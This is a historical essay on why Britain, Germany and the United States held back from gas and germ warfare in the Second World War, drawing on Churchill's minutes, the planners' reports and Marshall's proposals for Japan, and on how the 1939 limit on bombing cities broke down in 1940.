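Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who could not retaliate. A government close to defeat may feel almost as free to use gas against an enemy with plenty of its own, because the government may fall before retaliation matters. In the game described earlier, d falls as the end of the war approaches, until restraint is no longer the better choice. Britain expected an invasion in the summer of 1940 and Germany was collapsing in early 1945, so both should have been close to using gas. Churchill also wanted to use gas in July 1944, when Britain was winning.

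### The invasion beaches in 1940

British officers had doubts about the 1939 pledge even before France fell. At a meeting in April 1940, army and air staff noted that policy allowed gas only in retaliation, but that there might be "a change of heart" once the war became really grim. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, later printed extracts from the record of the meeting and other secret papers.

On 15 June, less than two weeks after the evacuation from Dunkirk, General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed in a memorandum called *The Use of Gas in Home Defence* that Britain use gas on invading troops even if the Germans had not used it. Men crowded on a beach in the confusion of a landing would be "a splendid target", he wrote, and aircraft could spray them at short notice, probably with a wider effect than high explosive. He argued that a country fighting for its existence should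 use whatever offered the best chance of success.

The Director of Home Defence replied that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in return for "a minor tactical surprise", and that German retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. The Director was assuming that Britain would still be fighting after the landing and would suffer for what it had done, whereas Dill was thinking about whether it would survive the landing. Major General Henderson, Dill's own chief of staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won", an objection that would have applied even if Germany had no gas.

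Churchill sided with Dill. In an official note of 30 June to General Hastings Ismay, his chief staff officer, he asked how much gas Britain was making and said there could be no better places for mustard gas than the beaches where Germans had landed. He saw no need to wait for Hitler, who would "certainly" use gas if he thought it would help him. Restraint depends on each side expecting the other to hold back, and Churchill no longer expected Hitler to do so. Waiting also had a practical drawback, because ground crews needed about 12 hours to fit spray equipment to their aircraft.

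By 8 October the air force had the equipment to attack a landing with gas. *Distribution of Gas Weapons in the United Kingdom*, an appendix to an air staff paper, lists the spray containers at each airfield. The Air Ministry (1940) gave the number of large containers in central storage.

| Size of spray container | Aircraft | At airfields | In reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 lb | Lysander | 250 | 66 |
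| 500 lb | Blenheim and Battle | 450 | 380 |
| 1,000 lb | Wellington | 26 | about 200 |

If each container held its nominal weight in mustard gas, the total was about 330 tonnes, slightly less than Carnevale's estimate of all the gas Italy used in Ethiopia. By Meselson's rule of five tons per square kilometre, that much could have caused heavy casualties among unprotected people over about 65 square kilometres, which is a large area of beach, though only a small part of southern England. German soldiers had masks, but these would not have protected their skin. Less gas was probably ready in September, when an invasion was most likely, and there were no more of the smaller containers until new production began. Gas bombs were more plentiful, and the Air Ministry had enough for them to make up a quarter of the average night bomb load indefinitely.

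The plans also covered neutral Ireland. If Germany had invaded it, bombers based in England would have attacked the landing force with gas. The Herald quotes a memorandum of May 1941 that gave control over the use of gas in Ireland, "including Eire", to the general commanding British troops there.

It is less certain that Britain had finally decided to use gas first. On 28 September Churchill wrote, in a minute that the Chiefs of Staff Committee quoted, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The air staff called its October paper a plan for retaliation, even though the appendix lists weapons for use "in the event of invasion". Churchill may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have meant only that Britain should not start gassing civilians, since his minute was about gassing German civilians. General Alan Brooke, who commanded the home forces from July, later added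 a note to his diary saying he had "every intention" of spraying mustard gas on the beaches. If the Germans had landed, Britain would probably have used gas first.

Using gas first would have broken Britain's pledge. The Anglo-French declaration of 1939 let the Allies respond as they saw fit if Germany broke any of the declaration's restrictions, and Britain could have cited the bombing of Warsaw. But the Geneva Protocol still bound Britain, and Dill did not use the declaration to justify his proposal. He argued from necessity, as any losing government could. In practice, then, the British promise applied only while the country was not facing conquest.

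Germany did not know of this plan, so it could not deter an invasion. If German commanders had discovered it, they would have had a reason to use gas before their troops reached the shore. Britain may also have overestimated its danger. Cockburn, in *Churchill’s secret chemical war*, reports that historians overwhelmingly think the invasion would have failed because the Royal Navy would have cut off the first troops ashore. A government that fears defeat can therefore abandon restraint even if it would have survived without using gas.

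### Churchill's minute of July 1944

About a week after the Normandy landings, Germany began bombarding Britain with V-1 flying bombs. According to American Heritage, the bombs killed 2,700 people, injured 10,000 and damaged more than 200,000 homes. The government expected the V-2 rocket to be much worse. Jones and Lewis (1987) recall in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* that intelligence officers feared up to 4,000 casualties from each rocket and estimated its warhead at three to seven tons, when it actually weighed about one ton.

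On 6 July Churchill sent Ismay a four-page minute asking for "a cold-blooded calculation" of how Britain would benefit from using gas, mainly mustard. He would use it only if Britain's survival was at stake or if it would bring victory a year sooner. If rockets seriously damaged London, however, he might ask the chiefs of staff to support gas attacks on the Ruhr and other German cities, on such a scale that most of the population would need constant medical attention. He dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, arguing that bombing open cities had been forbidden in the last war and now everyone did it.

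Churchill began his military argument with Normandy, where Germany could have drenched the landing beaches with gas. He thought only fear of retaliation had stopped it, and concluded that "what is to their detriment is to our advantage." He also thought Britain could probably deliver twenty tons of gas for every German ton.

Churchill's conclusion does not follow. He correctly saw that Germany was holding back because it expected to be worse off in a gas war, but he overlooked the possibility that Britain could be worse off too. In the game, P can be lower than R for both sides at once, which is what makes mutual deterrence possible.

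On 18 July Churchill suggested to the Crossbow Committee, which dealt with the V-weapons, that Britain might prevent the rocket attacks by threatening to use gas if they began. R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence, was present and recalled that several people spoke firmly against the idea and nobody supported it. On 25 July Churchill asked for the staff report within three days. In the text of his request given by *Churchill's 'N'* (2006), a blog post, he described his original request as one about "threatening to use" gas, although his minute of 6 July had asked about using it.

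This was a different kind of threat from his warning of May 1942, in which he promised to answer gas with gas. Rockets carried explosives, and Britain was already dropping explosives on German cities, so retaliation in kind was no longer much of a threat. A threat to use gas would have been stronger, but if Germany had ignored it, Britain would have had to back down or become the first to use gas.

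### The planners' reply

The Joint Planning Staff, which prepared studies for the chiefs of staff, answered in fourteen pages at the end of July. The planners had several reasons for refusing:

- Gas would take aircraft away from the bombing of German industry and cities, which they considered more effective.
- It would not be decisive.
- Germany would probably retaliate against Britain and perhaps elsewhere in Europe.
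- Gas could slow the Allied advance in France and turn French civilians against the armies that had started using it.
- The Germans might mistreat Allied prisoners, for example by making them work in contaminated areas.

The chiefs also thought that the Nazi government could control a frightened population more easily than the British government could. British civilians might resent a gas war their own leaders had started. Churchill had compared the quantities of gas each side could drop, but by the chiefs' reasoning, a ton of gas on London could harm the British war effort more than a ton on Essen would harm Germany's, because of the political effects of retaliation.

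By 1944 Britain's air force had more than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks, according to The Herald, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that Britain had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles. Planners listed the German cities with more than 100,000 people. But neither of Churchill's conditions for using gas was met. London was suffering, but Britain was not facing defeat, and Ismay reported that gas and germ warfare would have no decisive effect on the result or length of the war. The second condition could not have been met, because the European war ended little more than nine months later.

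Churchill gave way on 29 July, complaining that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He wanted to return to the subject "when things get worse". Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, argues that the military and the prospect of retaliation decided the matter, since the planners' report left out moral considerations. Retaliation was certainly one of the planners' reasons, but they also preferred explosives, and that would have counted against gas even if Germany had none. Legro traces this preference to the air force's belief in conventional bombing, which he thinks kept it from seeing that the bombing was not working as intended.

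The episode is also relevant to Morrow's prediction that the side close to victory would be the one to break a limit. Churchill was tempted partly because he was winning and had far more gas and aircraft than Germany. But winning also made his advisers reluctant, because Britain could expect to win without gas and so had little to gain from a new kind of warfare with uncertain results.

### Anthrax

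Although Churchill's minute did not mention germ weapons, the planners' report also discussed anthrax, code-named "N", because their instructions covered gas "or any other method of warfare" that Britain had refrained from using. They called it the only Allied germ weapon that could probably make a material difference before the end of 1945. Each 500-pound cluster bomb was to hold 106 four-pound anthrax bombs. The planners knew of no preventive treatment that would protect the Germans.

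But Britain had no anthrax bombs. Churchill had approved an order for 500,000 from the United States in March 1944, after his advisers told him that the power to retaliate was the only deterrent to a German germ attack. According to an official survey from that October, quoted by Jones and Lewis, Britain could not use anthrax on any effective scale before the spring of 1945. Britain planned to retaliate against six large cities, but the anthrax turned out to be so much weaker than expected that the attack might need eight times as many bombs. The chiefs decided not to order more. The only other weapon Britain had developed was a stock of five million pieces of poisoned cattle cake, made in 1942 to kill German cows.

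Historians disagree about what Churchill would have done with working anthrax bombs. Bernstein told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nazi Germany Was Planned Target*, that Churchill "might well have seriously considered" retaliating with anthrax for the V-1 attacks, though Bernstein guessed that Roosevelt would have vetoed it. Jones and Lewis object that Churchill asked only about gas, even before his staff had told him that anthrax bombs would not be ready. Their argument about what he asked for is stronger, but nobody can establish what he would have done if the planners had offered him a usable anthrax weapon.

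Bernstein also asked how a secret weapon could deter anyone. Jones and Lewis replied that announcing an unfinished weapon could have provoked a German attack or a faster German germ programme. This is a good reason for secrecy, but because the anthrax project was secret, it did not deter Germany during the war. At best it would have allowed Britain to retaliate after deterrence had failed.

### Germany's last months

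Germany in early 1945 fit the theory's conditions for breaking restraint better than Britain did in 1940 or 1944. It was losing, it had thousands of tons of tabun, and Hitler did not seem to care what happened to the country after him. Speer told the Nuremberg court that by February Hitler plainly meant to go on fighting without any consideration for the German people, because he confused their fate with his own. Speer said he had therefore planned to kill Hitler, Goebbels and Bormann, and had tried to obtain some of the new poison gas to do it.

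Most of the evidence about who in Germany wanted to use gas comes from Speer, whose testimony served his own interests in court. He blamed Goebbels, Ley and Bormann, none of whom could reply, and said that the military had opposed them. According to *War Crime Trials*, a newspaper report of June 1946, he also testified that three factories were fully occupied making the new gases, and that he stopped production against Hitler's wishes by cutting off their supplies.

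The military's own orders are better evidence, because officers issued them before anyone faced trial. Legro describes instructions from February 1945 to move chemical stocks out of the Allies' path rather than destroy them, to avoid an incident that the Allies could use as an excuse to start gas warfare. The stocks had top priority for scarce transport. On 18 April an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres. To prevent a gas war, the high command then recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused.

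Fear for the population could explain the officers' caution, since Allied aircraft could have gassed German cities almost without opposition. It does not explain Hitler's caution well because, if Speer described him correctly, he would not have given up a useful weapon to spare civilians.

By 1945 the Luftwaffe had too few aircraft to mount a large gas attack on Britain, and any attack would have brought a much heavier reply. But Germany also had artillery shells filled with tabun, which it could have fired at troops crossing the Rhine or the Oder. The shortage of aircraft therefore explains Germany's restraint against distant cities better than its restraint at the front.

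Obstruction by subordinates may have mattered more. Speer's interference with production could not have prevented gas attacks by itself, because Germany already had large stocks of tabun. But Hitler needed officers to move the shells, prepare the troops and give the order to fire. Legro notes that Frederic Brown, who wrote a history of restraint in chemical warfare, raised the possibility that Hitler ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers and officials did not carry them out. If this is true, Hitler had abandoned restraint, and only his subordinates' disobedience prevented the attacks.

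These subordinates, whose cooperation Hitler needed, had more to lose than he did. The model represents a country as a single player with one value of d, but a general who expected to live under Allied occupation had reason to care about retaliation and a later trial even if Hitler no longer did.

The last explanation is that Hitler disliked gas because he had been gassed in 1918. Bernstein suggests in American Heritage that this memory probably influenced him, along with fear of retaliation, but gives no evidence for it. Hitler still continued tabun production in October 1944 and boasted of Germany's monopoly. Ambros did say that Hitler had not wanted to use gas, so Hitler may have been personally reluctant, whatever the reason. The officers' fear of retaliation is much better documented than any of Hitler's motives.

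### Other countries near collapse

Poland in 1939, France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941 also faced disaster, and none of them adopted gas as a policy. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło, but apparently without orders from their high command.

In April 1942 an article in The New Republic tried to explain this restraint. It guessed that Britain, which was vulnerable to gas attacks from the air, had asked its allies not to start a gas war. Poland and France might also have had too little gas to compete with Germany, or might have trusted the Geneva Protocol and failed to prepare. None of this seemed to fit the Soviet Union, which had a strong chemical warfare service and, according to the article, could have slowed the German advance by contaminating the land it abandoned. The only explanations the article could suggest were that the Soviet Union's allies had influenced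 it or that it feared German gas production. The article also predicted that large-scale gas warfare would begin very soon.

The three governments may also have expected more of a future than the theory assumes. France sought an armistice and expected to survive under German domination. The Soviet Union lost enormous territory but kept fighting, and contaminating that territory would have harmed its own people. A government that can no longer defend the civilians its retreating army has left behind can still fear what the enemy will do to them.

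## The American debate over gassing Japan, 1943–1945

By the summer of 1945 the United States had little reason to fear a gas war. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had made little gas and had lost control of the air. American planners could therefore expect to do at least as well in a gas war as without one. The United States still did not use gas, although some of its senior officers had been urging its use since 1943.

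### Tarawa and the risk to Normandy

In November 1943 the capture of Tarawa, a small Pacific atoll, cost the United States more than 3,400 casualties in four days. In mid-December Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, urged his Army superiors to start using gas against Japan. American Heritage quotes his argument that America had "an overwhelming advantage" in gas, and that gas could shorten the Pacific war and save many American lives. He saw no danger of Japanese reprisals because American aircraft dominated the sky.

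Major General Thomas Handy of the Army's Operations Division turned him down, saying that using gas against Japan might provoke Germany to use it too. The Allies were about to attempt a landing in France that was already difficult enough, and Handy did not want to give the Germans "an excuse" to defend the beaches with gas. He did not say that gas was immoral or that it would fail against Japan.

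If Roosevelt had broken his pledge of June 1943 by gassing Japan, Germany would have had good reason to expect gas in Europe as well. It might then have decided to strike first, while Allied troops were crowded on the beaches, even though Allied bombers could still have gassed German cities in reply.

Handy was right about the stakes, but they were even higher than he knew. He was thinking of the older gases, since the Allies had not yet discovered tabun. After the war, an Army chemical warfare expert estimated that German gas could have delayed the invasion by six months, which would have given Germany time to complete its new V-weapons.

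Porter had some support in the press. Time's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* reported that readers shuddered at the editorial "We Should Have Used Gas At Tarawa", which ran in the New York *Daily News* and the Washington *Times-Herald*. Time thought Americans were right to oppose gas, but that they did so for the wrong reasons, because sensational writers had misled them about what it could do.

### Marshall's plan for Okinawa

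After the heavy losses on Iwo Jima in February and March 1945, General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, proposed using gas on Okinawa before American troops landed there. He later explained that the gas would have driven the inhabitants to a remote part of the island and kept the Japanese garrison in gas masks for about a week. He thought this would have weakened the defenders so much that the Americans could have taken the island with few deaths.

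The plan needed gas only to wear soldiers out, not to kill many of them, so Japanese masks would not have defeated it. Its weak point was Marshall's assumption that civilians without masks would get out of the way in time on an island under bombardment. The battle of Okinawa, fought without gas, was also terrible for civilians. The National WWII Museum puts the toll at nearly 12,500 Americans killed, about 110,000 Japanese military dead and between 40,000 and 150,000 civilian casualties, so it is hard to say whether the people of Okinawa gained from American restraint.

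Marshall recalled that the main obstacle was the British, who feared that Germany, in its last weeks, might retaliate with gas in Europe. The Combined Chiefs' rule on gas required British consent, so a British refusal was enough to stop him, and there is no record that he took the idea to Roosevelt. The episode supports the argument of *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* that the alliance controlled American policy. It also means that fear of retaliation was still restraining America in the spring of 1945, although the retaliation would have come from Germany and fallen mainly on America's allies.

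### The meeting of 29 May

That fear ended with Germany's surrender on 8 May. General Joseph Stilwell soon recommended gas for the invasion of Japan. He argued that the United States was free to use it and could avoid "the stigma" of gassing civilians by attacking only military targets. He was right that no treaty forbade it, but he ignored Roosevelt's public pledge.

On 29 May Marshall argued for using gas to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary. He wanted to use it against Japanese soldiers who fought to the death in caves and bunkers. He said it need not be the newest or most potent kind, and mustard gas might do: "just drench them and sicken them". He called gas no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, and said the Army could keep it away from civilians. He conceded that the public might object but thought the government could deal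 with that.

In the same conversation Marshall was more cautious than his colleagues about the atomic bomb. He suggested dropping it first on a purely military target such as a naval base. If that did not end the war, he proposed bombing a large manufacturing area, but only after warning the people there to leave. Two days later an advisory committee chose instead to aim the bomb, without warning, at a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, and Marshall, who was present, did not object.

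McCloy's minutes are the only record of what Marshall said on 29 May, and how the others reacted is less clear. Bernstein (2015) writes that neither Stimson nor McCloy showed any interest in gas and that both seemed uneasy. In his American Heritage article thirty years earlier, he had named McCloy as an important supporter who wanted to reconsider the policy because public pressure for gas might grow as casualties rose. McCloy may have come to support gas after the meeting, or he may have wanted only to review the policy, not to endorse gas.

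General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the southwest Pacific, supported using gas without Marshall's limits. He saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" on Japan itself at once.

### The Army paper and Leahy's reply

In early June, at Marshall's request, the Operations Division, which had rejected Porter's plea in 1943, wrote a paper in favour of gas. It said that gas would save American lives and that the British no longer feared German retaliation. Japan could still retaliate, but the planners expected it mostly to gas civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, and to do so "only to a limited extent".

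The Army's proposal put China, an ally, in serious danger of a gas attack. Roosevelt had promised in 1942 to treat such an attack as an attack on the United States. The planners did suggest that President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, discuss the question with Stalin at the Potsdam conference and then with Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader.

In the paper, the planners also accepted that American use of gas would weaken the moral restraints on it after the war. They thought this would make no practical difference, because an enemy in any future war would use chemical and germ weapons on the United States "on the opening day". If so, America would gain nothing later by holding back now. But this was a prediction, and Germany had just gone more than five years without using gas on its armed enemies in the West.

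Marshall sent the paper to the other chiefs. No reply survives from Admiral Ernest King, who headed the Navy, or General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces, but Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, did reply. Leahy had joined the chiefs partly because of Marshall, who recalled in the Marshall Foundation's *Tape 15* (1957) that he had pressed Roosevelt to bring Leahy home from France and make him chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as a neutral figure between the Army and the Navy.

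In 1944 Leahy told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare "would violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of", as well as the laws of war, and would amount to an attack on enemy civilians. On 20 June 1945 he replied sharply to Marshall that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out using gas first.

### Did Truman refuse?

Historians disagree about whether the proposal reached Truman. In the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*, Richard Frank writes that Marshall asked for Truman's approval in May. Frank says Marshall wanted to gas only soldiers in caves and bunkers who had rejected a demand to surrender, and that Truman refused, citing Roosevelt's policy. *American Heritage* concludes that Marshall apparently never brought his plans to Truman.

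The later papers fit American Heritage's version better. If Truman had refused in May, Marshall would have had little reason to order a staff paper in June, and Leahy could have settled the argument by citing Truman's decision instead of Roosevelt's. The Army's July briefing for Potsdam still described the policy change as something the chiefs had discussed informally and that only "the highest level" could decide. Frank cites no document for the refusal, but Marshall could have raised the matter privately and, after a discouraging answer, sought support from the other chiefs.

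He had opportunities. McFarland's *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (1945) lists Truman, Leahy, Marshall, King, Stimson and McCloy among those who met on 18 June to discuss the campaign against Japan, two days before Leahy sent his reply.

### The public and the troops

Around the time of Porter's plea, about 75 percent of Americans opposed using gas first. By June 1945 support for first use had risen to nearly 40 percent, and much of the increase came after Iwo Jima. The Army planners called this "considerable public demand" and believed an education programme could overcome the remaining prejudice. Time wrote that summer that nobody had asked the people for their opinion, apparently unaware of the polls.

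The same article shows why opinion was shifting. Japan was thought to have 1,750,000 men under arms, and on Okinawa one American soldier had died for every ten Japanese. At that rate, an invasion would kill at least 175,000 Americans, twice as many as had died in Europe. According to Time, most military thinkers believed that pouring gas into caves would save Allied lives.

The Army had also asked its own soldiers. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a declassified survey of enlisted men in Hawaii in 1944:

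| View of using gas against Japan | Share of soldiers |
|---|---|
| America should use it first if need be | 24% |
| America should use it only in retaliation | 67% |
| Neither of these | 9% |

The soldiers were no keener on first use than civilians had been a few months earlier, although an invasion would put their own lives at risk. Hardly any of them rejected gas altogether. The 67 percent would use it only in retaliation, which was roughly the position Roosevelt had announced.

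The men who had gone through tear gas in training were less willing than the others to use chemical weapons. The 2024 study takes this as evidence that a visceral experience can strengthen a taboo. The training may also have taught the same men that masks work and that gas is therefore less useful than people imagine.

The War Department's *What the Soldier Thinks* (1945), a digest of surveys for officers, gives some idea of that training. Air service troops in one Pacific zone had to go through a gas chamber once a month and wear a mask for half an hour a week. About eight in ten approved of the chamber. More than 80 percent felt they knew enough to protect themselves, and about two-thirds thought Japan was likely to use gas on American troops. One man suggested adding vomiting gas to the drill so that soldiers would learn how much their masks mattered.

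The digest and the 2024 study may draw on the same survey. The National Archives lists an October 1944 survey on chemical warfare training, given to 648 men of an air service command in the central Pacific. If the 24 percent came from this survey, it reflects the answers of men who mostly serviced and supplied aircraft. Infantrymen who expected to clear caves might have answered differently.

### Dolan's tragic choice

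A weapons taboo is a prohibition that people feel as a moral stigma, so they reject the weapon without weighing its costs and benefits. Marshall openly weighed those of gas, and *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) tries to explain how a taboo can be real and still fail to restrain someone like him.

Dolan's answer begins with psychological research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary gains. A hospital that lets a child die to save money causes outrage. But a hospital with one liver and two dying children faces a tragic choice, and people may forgive either decision because both sacrifice something sacred. Dolan argues that a weapons taboo can conflict with a national norm in the same way. In 1945 Marshall faced an international norm against using gas and a national norm against wasting his soldiers' lives. Dolan argues that the taboo can then stop restraining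 an individual leader. Whether the state breaks it may depend on how many other leaders, and how much of society, see the same conflict.

Much of what Marshall said fits this. He defended gas by the American lives it would save, and he defended the atomic bomb the same way in a 1957 interview, transcribed in the Marshall Foundation's *Marshall Interview Tape14* (2014). He also offered to use only older agents, and only against isolated defenders, though nobody placed such conditions on high explosive. These offers suggest that he did not see gas as just another weapon, although he may have made them to win over Stimson.

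But Marshall said that gas was no worse than weapons the Army was already using, whereas someone facing a tragic choice would have admitted that gas was terrible and argued that the alternative was worse. He may have been playing down a prohibition he was about to break, or he may equally never have felt it strongly. His staff rejected gas in 1943 mainly because of the danger to the Normandy landings, so the earlier record does not show that the Army was held back by a taboo that later gave way. Confirming Dolan's account would require evidence that Marshall had once found gas unthinkable.

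The second half of the theory fits the evidence better. Leahy also knew about the casualties and still refused to use gas, possibly because he did not see a choice between using it and losing American lives. After the war he, King and Arnold all indicated that there had been ways to end it without the atomic bomb. If they already believed in 1945 that blockade or bombing could defeat Japan, refusing gas need not have led to any soldier's death. However, Bernstein warns that many of those involved partly rewrote their history after Hiroshima. Public support for using gas rose as casualties grew, which also fits Dolan's argument, though ordinary fear and anger could have caused the rise.

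Leahy's conduct suggests that he objected to particular weapons more than to the killing of civilians. He condemned the atomic bombings as barbarous in his memoirs, but Bernstein finds no sign, even in Leahy's diary, that he said so to Truman or any colleague beforehand. American incendiary raids had killed about 80,000 people in Tokyo in March. A taboo can work this way because it applies to a type of weapon and may not cover equally deadly methods.

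### Why the proposal stalled

Leahy's moral objection is well documented, but he was the only one of the President's top military advisers to oppose Marshall's plan openly. The Navy and the Air Forces had their own reasons for not supporting it. Navy leaders believed that gas should not be used on civilians, but King also thought that, pound for pound, no chemical was as effective as high explosive. Arnold had turned down a plan to spray mustard gas on Japan's rice fields because his staff preferred to attack targets where the effect would be earlier and more certain.

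This preference did not make their methods gentler. On 13 August new orders gave priority to bombing Japan's railways, which carried rice to regions short of food. Frank estimates that the loss of the railways, the blockade and a failed harvest would together have left about half of Japan's 72 million people facing famine.

Roosevelt's pledge was a more direct obstacle. While he was alive, his known opposition discouraged planners from developing proposals that might have put pressure on him. To use gas after Roosevelt's death, Truman would have had to repudiate the pledge publicly or pretend that Japan had used gas first. An Army report warned that the government probably could not hide such a "framed incident" for long. The pledge therefore still constrained Truman after Germany, the most dangerous enemy it covered, had surrendered.

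The need for allied consent mattered less than it had in March, because Britain was no longer in danger, but it still gave the Army a reason to wait for Potsdam. Marshall also described what he was asking for as useful, but never as necessary. American Heritage argues that only a group of respected advisers insisting it was necessary could have changed Truman's mind.

The war ended before the planned invasion of Japan. Japan surrendered only fourteen weeks after Germany, and the landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, was not due until November. American restraint, with little fear of retaliation to support it, therefore had to last through only one summer of planning and was never tested by a campaign on Japanese soil. American Heritage and Frank both suggest that heavy losses there could have reopened the question of using gas, and Frank adds that the Army might then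 have used it more widely than Marshall first proposed.

By August Marshall was considering atomic bombs for much the same task. He had a staff officer ask how many would be ready to support the landing, and the answer was seven by 1 November. The officer and the man he asked discussed only one danger to American troops, that a bomb might fail to explode, and did not mention radiation.

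## How the limit on bombing cities collapsed, 1940–1942

American bombers were burning Japanese cities in 1945 while American officers argued over gas. The limit on bombing that Britain and Germany accepted in September 1939 had disappeared years earlier. By the spring of 1942, Britain was aiming at residential districts, and Germany was choosing English towns to bomb partly for their old buildings. Each government said it was retaliating, which was sometimes true, but stray bombs and plans made long beforehand also helped to end the limit.

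### Warsaw and the "defended" city

Germany bombed Warsaw from the first day of the war, but the heaviest raids came in late September 1939, when its army had surrounded the city and wanted it to surrender. According to *The Easy War*, a history of the Luftwaffe's first year of fighting, Wolfram von Richthofen, who directed the air assault, asked to destroy Warsaw completely because it would in future be "only a customs station". The High Command gave him narrower orders, to eliminate the installations that life in the city depended on. On 25 September about 400 aircraft attacked. Bombs and shells killed many thousands of civilians during the siege.

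Germany could defend these raids as part of a siege, since Polish troops held Warsaw and the Hague regulations protected only undefended towns. Legro notes that historians still disagree about whether Warsaw, and later Rotterdam, were defended cities or victims of terror raids. The siege argument could not justify bombing a city far behind the front, such as London or Cologne. But people abroad who heard that a capital was burning had little reason to make that distinction.

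Britain did not retaliate for Warsaw. The following month, the Cabinet decided that Britain should not be the first to "take the gloves off" while its air force was weaker than Germany's, according to Frederick Sallagar's *The Road to Total War* (1969), a study for the US Air Force. The French also opposed any attack that might bring German bombers over their own cities. Fear of reprisal therefore restrained the Allies for the first eight months of the war.

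The Cabinet would consider bombing the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only if German air attacks killed large numbers of civilians in an Allied country or if Germany invaded Belgium. The second condition meant that a ground invasion could end British restraint in bombing, regardless of how Germany used its own bombers.

### Mönchengladbach, Rotterdam and the decision of 15 May

Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands on 10 May 1940, and Churchill became Prime Minister the same day. On the night of 11–12 May, 37 British bombers attacked roads and railways in the German town of Mönchengladbach and killed four people. Legro calls this the first strategic raid of the war, though he thinks it may have been accidental. On 14–15 May the RAF bombed the town again and also bombed Aachen.

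The Cabinet was still debating whether to allow such raids, and the historian H. W. Koch has speculated that Bomber Command acted on its own authority. Legro finds the evidence inconclusive. When the air minister mentioned the second raid to the Cabinet on 15 May, his colleagues showed little irritation, which suggests that they had approved some limited operation by then.

On the afternoon of 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. Dutch troops were holding the city, and General Schmidt, the German commander on the ground, had requested dive bombers to support his assault. Sallagar recounts that Schmidt tried to cancel the attack when he thought the Dutch were about to surrender. Heavier bombers came instead of dive bombers, and he fired flares to warn them off, but at least half did not see the flares or did not heed them. The raid killed about 980 civilians, but the first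 reports abroad put civilian casualties at 30,000.

The British Cabinet approved attacks on the Ruhr the next day, and almost a hundred bombers took off that night but did negligible damage. Bomber Command no longer had to keep to the 1939 declaration's narrow definition of military objectives. It could now attack targets "as closely related as possible" to purely military establishments, which could include many factories.

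Two British official histories connect this decision to Rotterdam. Sallagar accepts the connection but thinks Britain would eventually have bombed German industry even without it. The air staff had suggested attacking the Ruhr while Germany was still fighting in Poland. German troops had crossed the Meuse on 13 May, and the Allies were facing defeat in France. Rotterdam therefore probably affected the timing of the decision more than its substance. Sallagar adds that ministers did not realise how grave the step was, because they believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose.

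### Germany's summer of inaction

Germany did not retaliate for the May raids. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, wanted revenge, but Hitler dismissed the idea. He suggested that somebody in Britain had lost his head over the disaster in France, or that the RAF had acted without the Cabinet's permission. Legro points out that the German leaders knew about the raids, because reports by the SS security service had noted them. He writes that throughout the campaign in the west, German bombers attacked strategic targets only during four days in June, when they hit aircraft factories in Paris and fuel dumps in Marseilles.

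Germany waited almost four months before its assault on London, whereas in Morrow's data a second violation usually followed the first within days.

Hitler held back for mainly practical reasons. He expected Britain to make peace, his air force was busy helping the army in May and June, and he regarded terror bombing as a way to finish off an enemy that was already beaten. On 30 June General Alfred Jodl, his chief of operations, recommended in a memorandum "periodic terror attacks, proclaimed as reprisals" to break British resistance. In his order of 1 August for the air war against Britain, Hitler reserved for himself the decision to carry out terror attacks in reprisal. So two months before Britain bombed Berlin, Germany was already planning to describe attacks on British cities as reprisals.

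German forbearance did not stop the British raids, which continued through the summer. British leaders had expected an enormous German attack on their cities since before the war, and most likely took each quiet week as a delay in that attack. A government may let a violation pass in the hope of preserving a limit, but this can work only if the enemy recognizes the restraint.

### The bombs on London and the raid on Berlin

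On the night of 24 August 1940, about a dozen German aircraft bombed London. Sallagar says their intended targets were aircraft factories at Rochester and Kingston and oil tanks at Thameshaven, down the Thames. World History Encyclopedia's *London Blitz* mentions only an oil terminal, while the International Churchill Society writes that the crews were aiming for airfields and made a navigation error. The bombs started fires in the City, London's financial district, and destroyed homes in places such as Bethnal Green. Four people died, according to Legro.

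The best evidence that the raid was an accident is that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London without his permission. The evidence about what happened to the crews is weaker. The German writer Cajus Bekker reported in a book that a staff officer remembered a teletype from Göring demanding to know which crews were responsible. In Sallagar's reading, Göring threatened to transfer their commanders to the infantry. Legro cites the same page for the claim that the crews themselves were sent to the infantry. Sallagar could not judge how reliable Bekker was, because the book has no documentation and none of the other German works he consulted mentioned the incident.

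HistoryNet takes the opposite view, claiming that the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, proves that Nazi leaders planned the raid of 24 August well in advance. Jodl's memorandum shows that they had thought about bombing London. But a planned assault would probably have begun with more than a dozen aircraft; two weeks later, the Luftwaffe sent about 300 bombers to London in a single afternoon.

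Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and British bombers attacked Berlin that night. Legro writes that Britain sent about 100 aircraft, while HistoryNet gives 70 and reports slight damage and no German deaths. Bomber Command would have preferred an easier target, since Berlin was near the limit of its aircraft's range. Its bombers returned on 28, 30 and 31 August, and the raid of the 28th caused a few casualties in the city centre.

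Whether Churchill knew that the bombs on London were a mistake is still in dispute. The Past's *The Battle of Britain* gives the popular version, in which he took them for a deliberate attack on civilians. Sallagar agrees that the British could not have known the bombing was a mistake. German aircraft had already bombed other ports, and an invasion seemed imminent, so an attack on the capital was the logical next step.

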